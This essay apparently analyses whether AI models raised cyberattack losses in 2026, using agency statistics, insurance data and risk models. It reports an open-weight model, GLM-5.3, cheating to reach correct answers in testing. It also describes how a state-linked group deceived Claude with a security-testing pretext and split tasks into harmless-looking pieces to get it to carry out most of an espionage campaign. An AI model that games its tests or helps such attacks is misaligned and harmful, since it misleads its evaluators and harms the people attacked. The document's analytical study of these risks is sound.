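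Some tests probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks but almost seven months behind on the simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or planning ability. But real attacks are more like the networks. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on practice cyber tasks, which may have raised its test scores more than its skill in unfamiliar situations. Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating to reach correct answers during testing, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

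The lag also varies widely between open-weight models. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall cyber score of 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Three months later, Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5. An attacker needs only the best open-weight model, so one developer's success can shorten the lag for all attackers.

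Other considerations suggest that attackers are closer to the frontier than the tests imply. AISI didn't try to get the most out of the open-weight models, whereas attackers can adapt them to a particular job. An older model that always complies may also be more useful to an attacker than a newer one that mostly refuses. An experiment by Epoch AI gives some idea of what such a model can do. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

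That experiment complicates the index's estimate for the same model. If the six to seven months count back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the index puts it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Yet Fasano and colleagues write that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and give GLM-5.3 as the example. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 is weaker at other parts of an attack but especially good at building exploits, which is the part that matters to owners worried about slow patching.

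Hardware adds a delay that comparisons of release dates leave out. The best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, so most attackers would have to rent servers, which leaves payment records, or wait for smaller models. *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Attackers also need time to build a new model into their tools.

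### Which models attackers used in the autumn

In its 24 November post on the rise in AI-assisted attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC said that attackers' costs had fallen largely because agentic attack tools were widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", Martin reports. (An API lets programs use a company's model.) The agency did not name the Astra models or Mythos as the cause. Its explanation could support two opposite conclusions.

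Someone who thinks attacks simply grow as attackers' tools improve can argue that attackers didn't need the frontier gains of 2026, because they did well against familiar weaknesses with models that were cheap and good enough. AISI's cost figures support this. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less at list prices. For an attacker trying old flaws on thousands of targets, that saving may be worth more than any extra skill. Months earlier, the security researcher Joshua Saxe made a related argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a model criminals can run privately could help them with many parts of their work at once.

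People who expect a new kind of threat can argue that the autumn was an early sign of it. If attacks rose markedly with models several months behind the frontier, they should rise again when open-weight models reach Astra's level.

The NCSC's statement supports the first conclusion less than it seems to. Resellers may well offer the public versions of strong closed models, so some of the attackers may have used those. The agency also knows only about attacks that somebody detects and reports, which are less likely to include those by spies with better models. Cheap open models also aren't necessarily weak. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as the closed frontier of the previous winter, and the rise began in September, soon after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. That timing is weak evidence that the models caused the rise, since attack tools were improving too. But if the models did help,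 attackers were benefiting from frontier gains some months late.

The preview argument also has a gap, because we can't infer the size of the next rise from a rise in the autumn. Early gains in skill may have been enough to exploit neglected systems, and further gains may add little until attackers turn to better-defended ones.

The two readings make different predictions for 2027.

| | If frontier gains are not needed | If the autumn was a preview |
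|---|---|---|
| Attacks after an open-weight model reaches Astra's level | Keep growing at about the earlier pace | Speed up within months |
| Ways in | Still mostly known flaws and stolen passwords | More zero-days, including in attacks by criminals |
| Victims | Mostly organisations without basic security | A growing share that patch promptly and monitor their networks |
| What drives growth | Lower prices and easier tools | Stronger models |

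The total number of attacks is the least useful of these signs, because falling prices could push it up under either reading. The kind of victim is more informative. If organisations with the Cyber Essentials certificate keep making far fewer insurance claims than others after such a model appears, stronger models have probably not changed much. If that gap shrinks quickly, it would strongly support the preview reading.

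Delaying attackers' access to a capability by five months is worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix flaws, but it achieves little if attackers don't need the withheld model. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had made the dispute over who should get Mythos irrelevant. That is persuasive if the aim is to keep a capability from attackers permanently.

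The test can start when an open-weight model first completes Zero Energy. Anyone able to run that model will then have roughly the skill that prompted the NCSC's December warning, without the safeguards. If a year then passes with no change in who gets hacked or how, the preview reading will be hard to defend. If no open-weight model completes Zero Energy in 2027, that year will provide little evidence about which reading is right.

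## What attacks recorded since 2025 show

Serious attacks on Britain were rising steeply before any of the 2026 models appeared. The NCSC dealt with 204 incidents it considered nationally significant in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). None were in the agency's highest category, but 18, up from 12, were in the second-highest, which covers attacks that seriously affect central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population.

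A few attacks in 2025 were very expensive. Slaughter and May's *Same Warnings. Same Threats. Bigger Consequences* (2025) puts the cost of the attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer at over £300 million. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the company about £196 million directly. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the damage from large attacks, estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost the whole economy £1.9 billion. This figure is higher because suppliers lost work while the factories were shut.

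The NCSC's next review covers the year to 31 August 2026, so it includes nearly five months after Mythos Preview was announced. The 2024 figures in this table are from the agency's 2024 review.

| Year to end of August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

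Nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, to slightly below their 2024 level. This counts against the prediction that serious attacks would multiply as soon as Mythos Preview existed. But few people had access to that model, and the review stops just before the rise that the NCSC reported in the autumn.

The year to August 2025 may also have been unusual. The agency helped with almost the same number of incidents as in the year before, but it rated 48% of them nationally significant, compared with 21% in 2024 and 24% in 2026. Either the attacks were worse that year or the agency rated them differently. If the number of nationally significant incidents returned to 204 next year, that would be a rise of 155% in one year but no change since 2025.

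### Fewer ransomware reports, more names on leak sites

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separately counts the cyber incidents that organisations report to it. It recorded 1,371 between July and September 2026, the most in any quarter, according to *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026). Reports from charities and voluntary organisations rose from 79 to 145 in a quarter, while those from schools and childcare fell from 135 to 115.

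Ransomware did not cause the record. The ICO received 1,253 ransomware reports in 2023, 752 in 2024, 620 in 2025 and 321 in the first nine months of 2026. The ICO put most of the incidents in the record quarter into a catch-all category for attacks other than phishing, ransomware and malware, so it is unclear what the new attacks were.

Extortion seems to be growing, judging by the "leak sites" where many gangs name victims and threaten to publish their files. The security firm Sophos counted more than 1,200 new names worldwide in October 2026, its highest monthly total and nearly two-thirds more than a year earlier. About 350 British organisations had appeared on the sites by mid-November, roughly 50% more than the year before.

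Both counts could be accurate. Some gangs now steal files without locking them, and it is unclear whether the ICO records such attacks as ransomware. Gangs also mostly name victims who haven't paid. Suppose they attack 100 companies and 40 pay, so they name 60. If only 25 of the next 100 pay, they name 75, which is 25% more with no increase in attacks.

Ransom income was falling before 2026. Chainalysis revised its estimate for 2023 to $1.25 billion and put 2024 at about $814 million, a fall of 35%. Victims who refuse to pay still bear the costs of disruption and repair, so total losses may not have fallen as much.

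### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first well-documented case of AI doing most of an attack also came before the 2026 models. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes an operation that Anthropic detected that September. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

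The operators told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences, and they split the work into pieces that looked harmless. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The group relied mostly on common, freely available security software.

Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Checking can use up much of the time that automation saves. If a model does 90% of the work but checking adds 10% of the original total, the same people can run five times as many operations as before, instead of ten times as many.

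Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details needed to check its account. The company's estimate of Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have attacked or broken into without Claude. The case is good evidence that a state's hackers found AI worth using on real targets, but weak evidence that they did more damage with it.

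### The autumn of 2026

In its post of 24 November, the NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, based on incidents that organisations in several sectors had reported. The attackers used agentic attack tools, originally made for authorised security tests, that let a model carry out many steps by itself. Martin reports that the AI agents ran familiar programs and exploited familiar weaknesses, and that the programs gave attackers "no new capability".

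The NCSC nevertheless thought the tools helped attackers. Agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run in large numbers. Within minutes, they can find a forgotten access key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the intruder a foothold for later use. A foothold may lead to a large loss or to none, so the losses from these attacks won't be clear for some time.

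On 25 September a hacker directed AI agents at more than 1,200 websites and left them to run on their own, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). Over the next few weeks the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. Researchers told Reuters that the hacker had spent about $5,000 on model usage, or roughly $50 per break-in.

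| | Campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Campaign from 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | State-sponsored group | One hacker |
| Targets | About 30 organisations | More than 1,200 websites |
| Known successes | A small number | About 100 companies |
| People's part in the attack | A few important decisions in each intrusion | None after the start |

The second campaign had about 40 times as many targets, but the two attackers had different goals. Spies choose organisations that hold particular secrets, while this hacker could move on whenever a site proved difficult. The researchers found no successful break-in at about eleven in twelve of the sites.

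The $50 also covers only model usage, not the hacker's time or any work needed to make money from the break-ins, which earlier evidence suggests is often the harder part. A break-in can mean anything from reading a few customer records to controlling a company's network. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that attempts have become cheap and can succeed in large numbers, but it doesn't show how much the victims lost.

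Losses are clearer in an October attack on OpenCode, an AI coding service. Forlini reports that the attackers got into 1.4% of users' accounts and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. The service's founder said an AI model had attacked its systems continuously for 48 hours.

Attackers also used these tools against governments. In October an intruder broke into systems at the European Commission, reportedly with the tool attracting the most attention at the time. According to Martin, the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same tool. On 5 December the FBI added that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). That warning is about attempts, so we can't infer from it how many succeeded. Loss statistics can also miss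 the harm from attacks like the one on the Commission, because stolen documents can seriously harm a government without any loss of money.

### What AI contributed to the Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and finally taking control of an AI tool.

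The dispute is about the significance of that AI tool, which belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence about whether frontier models give attackers more skill. The attackers used the permissions Binance had given its tool, much as they might have used an employee's account. AI still played a part in the loss, and companies that give AI agents access to money or passwords create more opportunities for such thefts. The theft belongs in an estimate of AI's total effect on cyber risk, but probably shouldn't affect whether Mythos or Astra is on public sale.

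North Korean hackers had already stolen about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, before the 2026 models existed. They did it by compromising a developer's computer at a company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. The Binance theft was about four times as large. Chainalysis put all cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 at $3.4 billion, so the Binance theft alone will make the 2026 total far higher. Anyone who attributes all of that theft to AI will estimate a much larger increase than someone who accepts Segal's argument.

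### Eight times as many reports in Japan

The Japanese figures come closest to a tenfold rise. Businesses in Japan must report certain leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 2,094 reported incidents of unauthorised access from the start of the fiscal year in April to 16 October. Of these, 303 were in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, which leaves 961 for April to August, or about 192 a month.

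| Period | Reports | Reports per day | October's daily rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 | 15 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 | |

The daily rate in October was about eight times the rate in spring and summer, and fifteen times the average for the previous fiscal year. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) calls the rise explosive, which is fair. These numbers are evidence against the view that nothing has changed, but they don't show that harm rose eightfold.

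The number of reports doesn't measure damage, since a leak of a few hundred email addresses and the theft of a hospital's patient records can each produce one report. If the additional incidents in October did on average a quarter as much damage as those in spring, total damage per day rose only 2.8 times. The additional incidents could also have done more damage on average than those in spring, and six of the incidents since April each exposed the data of more than 10 million people. The total of 260 million people affected is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

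One attack can also lead to many reports. In 2023 a break-in at Capita, a British company that handles pensions and other services, led about 90 organisations to report data breaches to the ICO. If attackers find a flaw in software used by hundreds of Japanese websites, or break into a company that runs them, the number of reports can jump within days. The number then depends both on how many customers the software or company has and on how active attackers are.

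The data on the burst also cover only sixteen days. If the rate had returned to its spring level on 17 October and stayed there, the burst would have added only about a third to a year's reports. If the October rate continues until the fiscal year ends in March, Japan will have about 10,700 reports, 8.5 times as many as the year before. The November and December figures will therefore matter much more than the first burst.

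Break-ins are also reported only after someone discovers them, so some may have happened weeks or months earlier. When a dozen well-known companies announce leaks in one week, others check their own systems and find old intrusions. This could explain part of the October rise, but probably not most of it, since 830 reports in 16 days would require many earlier break-ins to have gone unnoticed.

Finally, nobody has published how many of the attacks used AI. *Double Trouble* says many did, but Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) says only that the attacks are "believed" to have begun using it. If AI caused all the additional reports, it multiplied the number of reports by 8.3. If it caused only half of the additional reports, there would have been about 29 reports a day without it, and AI multiplied the number by 1.8.

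The rise seems to have been much smaller elsewhere. Sophos's worldwide leak-site count for October, which covers the same weeks, was up by less than 70% on the year before. Leak sites record only extortion, so the count could miss most of what happened in Japan, but an eightfold worldwide rise in serious break-ins would probably have increased extortion by more than that.

### Attribution, detection and surveys

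Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. A model that writes a phishing email leaves no mark on it, and one that runs an ordinary scanning program produces much the same traffic as a person running it. Speed and repetition are clues, but the automated scripts that attackers have used for decades are also fast and repetitive. The best evidence comes from an AI developer's records or from files that an attacker left exposed, and both sources over-represent careless attackers.

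Companies don't discover or report every attack, but reported attacks can still show how many times the true number has multiplied, as long as the share reported stays the same. If companies report one break-in in ten both before and after a new model appears, reported and actual break-ins grow by the same factor. If the share rises to two in ten because of new rules or better detection, reports double even when the number of attacks hasn't changed.

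The autumn attacks may be unusually easy to count. The NCSC says that agentic attack tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect. Suppose companies notice 30% of break-ins by people and 90% of those by AI agents. If attackers switched entirely to agents but broke into the same number of companies, recorded break-ins would triple. The NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter. If they are, recorded break-ins could fall even as actual break-ins increase.

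Staff at several British security firms that help victims recover told Martin that they were turning clients away, while others said they were busy but coping. This suggests a real increase in demand but not necessarily a large one, because a firm whose specialists are already busy 90% of the time reaches capacity after an 11% rise.

Vendors' surveys need more care. IBM (2026), which sells security services, announced that AI-driven attacks had "surged 56%" over the past year. The figure comes from a study of 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than a quarter of them reported AI-generated attacks, up from 16% in the previous year's study. A 56% rise takes 16% to 25%, so the "surge" seems to be in the share of breached organisations that reported such attacks. Because the study included only breached organisations, it can't show whether breaches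 became more common.

IBM also says that AI-driven breaches cost an average of $6 million, but AI didn't necessarily make them more expensive. The energy and financial sectors had the highest concentration of AI-enabled attacks, and in Britain they were also among the sectors with the costliest breaches, so attackers may be using AI against richer victims. The most common AI-enabled attack was impersonation with fake audio or video, which has little to do with finding and exploiting software flaws, the ability that made Mythos Preview controversial.

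### Whether losses and insurance claims rose too

IBM's figures suggest the average loss per breach in Britain fell slightly, from £3.29 million to £3.13 million. IBM credits better defences, but a 5% change could easily come from a different mix of companies in the sample. The average British breach in the study involved about 30,000 records, so the figures represent ordinary breaches better than disasters like the one at Jaguar Land Rover. The data also end before Mythos Preview appeared.

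New Zealand's NCSC publishes incident counts and losses together every quarter. The figures come from its *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026), *Quarter Two Cyber Security Insights 2026* (2026) and *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Incidents reported | Potentially nationally significant | Direct losses (NZ$) | Loss per report (NZ$) |
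|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 1,164 | 77 | 5.6 million | 4,800 |
| April–June | 1,129 | 92 | 2.7 million | 2,400 |
| July–September | 1,694 | 179 | 5.9 million | 3,500 |

Reported losses between July and September were more than double those of the previous quarter. They were only 5% higher than in the first quarter, although the number of incidents was 46% higher. Losses halved and then doubled within nine months, so a single quarter can't establish a trend. The number of potentially nationally significant incidents is more worrying, since it rose in both quarters and nearly doubled in the second.

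The New Zealand losses are also a poor guide to the cost of break-ins. Individuals accounted for NZ$5.2 million of the NZ$5.6 million lost in the first quarter, and scams and fraud are among the most common incidents. American figures have the same problem. The FBI received about 2% fewer complaints of internet crime in 2024 than in 2023, but the average loss per complaint rose by 36%. Total reported losses rose by a third to $16.6 billion, mostly because of fraud such as fake investments.

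Insurance claims are better evidence of attacks on companies, because insurers investigate before they pay. The Association of British Insurers reported that its members paid £197 million in cyber claims in 2024, up from £59 million in 2023. Payments more than tripled before the 2026 models were released, so it would be risky to attribute a similar rise now to AI. Insurers usually publish yearly totals well after the year ends, and large claims take months to settle, so payments for autumn 2026 will not be clear until sometime in 2027.

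Insurance claims also leave out much of the damage. Marks & Spencer recovered £100 million from insurers, about a third of its losses, and Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber policy when it was attacked. A rise in attacks that mostly affected small uninsured firms, or victims of spying who never found out, would hardly appear in claims.

### Data that would show a tenfold rise

Total losses offer a crude test that doesn't depend on anyone's reporting rules. Malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, according to government research reported by Constantin. Ten times that is £147 billion, about 5% of the country's economic output. It works out to more than £12 billion a month, or about six attacks as costly as the one on Jaguar Land Rover. Losses on that scale couldn't stay hidden for a year, though they might for a few weeks if most victims had not yet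 discovered the break-ins.

Insurers could detect a smaller or more recent rise by following the same group of customers. Suppose 100,000 companies hold policies, 1.5% of them make a claim each year and the average loss is $100,000. Yearly losses are then $150 million. If 6% made claims and the average loss rose to $250,000, losses would be ten times as high. The insurer would notice the increase in claims within a month, because it would receive about 500 instead of the usual 125. It would need longer to establish the average loss, because the most expensive claims settle last.

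Regulators could make their counts more useful by recording when each break-in happened as well as when the company reported it, and by grouping reports that share a cause. The 100 companies that one hacker broke into in the autumn would then appear as 100 victims of one campaign. To account for changes in detection, investigators could check the systems of a random sample of organisations every year, whether or not the organisations suspected an attack. The sample would need to be large. If 2% of organisations suffered a serious break-in each year, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20, enough to recognise a tenfold rise but not a 25% rise.

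Even a proven tenfold rise in losses would not show that AI caused it. Investigators would need to record which parts of each attack a model carried out and estimate whether the attacker could have managed without it. The simplest approach is to compare kinds of attack that AI helps with a lot with kinds it hardly helps with. If losses from the first kind rose tenfold while losses from the second doubled, AI's contribution would be closer to fivefold. Attackers may switch from the second kind to the first, which would exaggerate the difference, so total losses from both kinds would have to rise as well.

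## Could rare catastrophes raise the total tenfold?

Counts of recent attacks are a poor guide to the rarest and costliest ones. Cyber losses seem to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous losses can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, so a country could lose far more than the year before despite having fewer attacks. The Jaguar Land Rover attack cost an estimated £1.9 billion, about as much as 600 average British breaches in IBM's study, although the estimate also includes suppliers' losses.

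The largest attacks' share of the total cost depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they become costlier. If attacks ten times as costly are ten times as rare, those costing $1 million to $10 million add as much to the total as those costing $1 billion to $10 billion. If they are only five times as rare, each tenfold band of cost adds twice as much as the band below it, and the largest attacks account for most of the total.

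In a hypothetical country, ordinary attacks cost $5 billion a year, and a single $100 billion event has a 1% chance of happening each year. AI then doubles ordinary losses and makes the large event ten times as likely.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly chance of the $100 billion event | 1% | 10% |
| Expected yearly loss from that event | $1 billion | $10 billion |
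| Total expected loss | $6 billion | $20 billion |

The risk is now 3.3 times what it was. But in nine years out of ten the country would lose $10 billion, and anyone looking at the recorded losses would conclude that the risk had doubled. The chance of going ten years without the large event would be 35%.

For the risk to rise tenfold, the total would have to reach $60 billion. With ordinary losses at $10 billion, the large event would have to become either 50 times as likely, happening every two years on average, or ten times as likely and five times as costly.

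The result depends heavily on the original chance of the large event. The next table changes only that number. AI still doubles ordinary losses and makes the event ten times as likely.

| Original yearly chance | Total before | Total after | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $5.2 billion | $12 billion | 2.3 |
| 1% | $6 billion | $20 billion | 3.3 |
| 5% | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

We can't tell from history which row is closest. No known cyberattack has cost close to $100 billion, but if the chance of one that costly had been 5% in each of the past 30 years, there would still have been a 21% chance of seeing none.

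### Why AI might raise the tail most

Many organisations depend on the same software and suppliers. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurers' research body, warned that cyberattacks can hit many people and businesses at once. The law firm DAC Beachcroft argues that models like Mythos make it much more likely that someone will find and use a hidden flaw that many companies share. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 gives some idea of the scale. It accidentally crashed less than 1% of Windows computers for a short time, and the insurance analysts Parametrix put the direct cost to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

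Shared software does not by itself raise the expected loss. If 1,000 companies each have a separate 1% chance of a break-in each year, about ten are hit a year. If they all rely on one supplier that has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, all 1,000 are hit once every hundred years on average, which is still ten a year. The expected loss rises only if each victim loses more when many are hit at once.

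That seems likely, because victims compete for help from the same security firms. In late October, another client reported a breach to the Israeli firm Sygnia, and Guy Segal, who works there, realised that the company had reached its limit (Satter, 2026, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*). A factory that could have reopened in a week with expert help might need a month without it. If the autumn's attacks exhausted some of these firms, a much larger wave could greatly increase the loss per victim.

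AI could also make simultaneous attacks easier. A group with enough skilled people to attack one water company could use copies of a model to try fifty. Hendrycks's point about infrastructure that operators rarely update adds to this worry. Goldstein points out that Project Glasswing would at first reach only a tiny percentage of the world's vulnerable infrastructure.

More capable small groups would matter most if some of them wanted destruction for its own sake. Governments can try to deter other governments by threatening to retaliate, but that threat means little to a group with no territory. Some disasters might also happen without a deliberate attacker. *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), by CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, gives the example of someone who orders an AI agent to make $1 million in 48 hours and sets no limits on how.

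### What stands in the way

To physically damage a plant such as a power station, an attacker who has taken over the company's computers still has to understand the plant's particular process and get past safety equipment that may not be connected to the network. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after months of preparation. Staff restored it within about six hours, largely by going to substations and operating the switches by hand.

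Manual operation is a good defence, but it depends on having enough people who still know how. Ukraine's operators were used to working manually, while a more automated utility might struggle. Manual operation is also hardly possible for a payment system that handles millions of transactions an hour.

Few attackers want mass harm, either. Criminals want victims who can pay, and a national disaster brings far more police attention than an ordinary ransom attack. Horne said hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. Such states can often break in already, so AI can't raise their success rate much. A small group's chance of success could rise tenfold, but it may start close to zero.

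This argument covers deliberate catastrophes better than accidental ones. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 reached its office computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The criminals later said they wanted money and hadn't meant to cause problems for society. NotPetya spread far beyond the country it targeted. More attacks could therefore make a disaster more likely even if the attackers don't want one.

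Insurance Day's *AI, cyber risk and the pace of loss* is sceptical in a more limited way. It argues that Mythos matters because it leaves less time to respond to existing attacks, not because it makes new ones possible. But less time could be enough to make rare catastrophes more likely, if attackers reach most users of a widely shared program before those users can fix it.

### What the official warnings predict

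In June, Horne said the NCSC judged that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In November, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers could be criminals or states, including China and Russia, and that the attacks could include ransomware with AI-powered malware.

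"Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance in British intelligence assessments. But the NCSC was forecasting attacks, not catastrophes. Britain's critical infrastructure includes hospitals and banks, so ransomware in one hospital's offices would probably fulfil the forecast. Attacks on this infrastructure are also common, with Computer Weekly reporting 200 linked to hostile states in the first five months of 2026. The NCSC counted only 80 nationally significant incidents of any kind in the year to August, so most of those 200 attacks probably did limited damage.

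The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), suggests that the British forecast has already come true in its weakest sense, at least outside Britain. (An executive order tells American agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The warning counts government and law enforcement among the infrastructure sectors under attack. Attackers used AI at stages from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. Stealing a police force's files can do serious harm, but it doesn't interrupt the electricity supply.

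*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI named no victims or attackers. It adds that CISA, the American cyber defence agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure organisations. These warnings are good evidence that attackers are using AI against important targets, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a $100 billion loss, which neither agency estimated.

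Financial authorities worry about how closely banks and payment systems depend on one another. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements writing in their own names, argue that AI helps both attackers and defenders but that the costs may favour attackers. They also explain that companies may do too little to prevent a shared disaster, because a bank that pays to find a flaw in common software bears the whole cost while also protecting the other banks that use the software.

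The economists estimate that a full attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in model usage, and that the cheapest models could reduce that to between $50 and $100. The saving matters much less to a well-funded group planning to disrupt a payment system than to a criminal trying thousands of small firms, so cheaper models may raise ordinary losses more than catastrophic ones. The economists do not estimate how much the risk changes, but they expect the change to depend on who has access to the best models, who has the computing power to run them, and what those people want.

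In October the finance ministers of the G7, a group of large rich economies, approved exercises simulating AI-driven attacks on banks (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). This shows that they take the possibility seriously, but governments also rehearse disasters they consider very unlikely.

### SaferAI's attempt to calculate the multiplier

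The most detailed public attempt to calculate how much AI raises cyber risk comes from SaferAI, a safety research organisation, and its partners. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a kind of attacker, target and method, and they range from email fraud by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. Two concern sabotage of infrastructure.
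2. Split the risk in each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage of the attack.
3. Estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get little or no help from AI, using past cases and published data.
4. Choose a measure of AI skill. The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.
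5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from these tests.
6. Draw random values from the experts' ranges and multiply them, many times over, to get a range for the expected yearly loss.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as people with different specialities.

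With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in email fraud by amateurs. Expected losses were higher still if a model could solve the hardest tasks the researchers had chosen. No single factor drove the increases across all the scenarios, which supports the earlier point that several modest changes can multiply into a large one.

Expected losses fell in two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and spying by top states. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI estimates. Cutting a few huge losses from a range lowers the average even if the actual risk is unchanged, so part of the fall came from how the simulated experts treated extreme losses.

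The difference between human and simulated experts matters even more. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten, the size of the rise in dispute. The two groups mostly agreed about the chances of success, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often as much as 70% lower. If two of these estimates are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, an elevenfold difference.

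Even without that problem, the estimates would be too uncertain to distinguish a threefold rise from a tenfold one. Suppose experts can estimate the change in each of the four factors to within a factor of two, and their errors are independent. The product is then uncertain by about a factor of four either way, so an estimate that risk has tripled would be consistent with anything from a 25% fall to a twelvefold rise.

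Murray and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, which probably pushes the estimates too high. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which pushes the estimates too low. Hendrycks fears that AI could enable such attacks, for example by amateurs on a kind of plant that no amateur has ever attacked. The starting risk in that case is zero, so the increase can't be expressed as a multiple.

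The risk models are least reliable for catastrophes. The researchers think that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, but they did not model the tail separately and relied on experts to account for it in their averages. For the two infrastructure scenarios, they used simulated experts, who judged that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits. That is no longer true of Astra. The results for more capable AI are probably a better guide to 2026, but they are also more uncertain.

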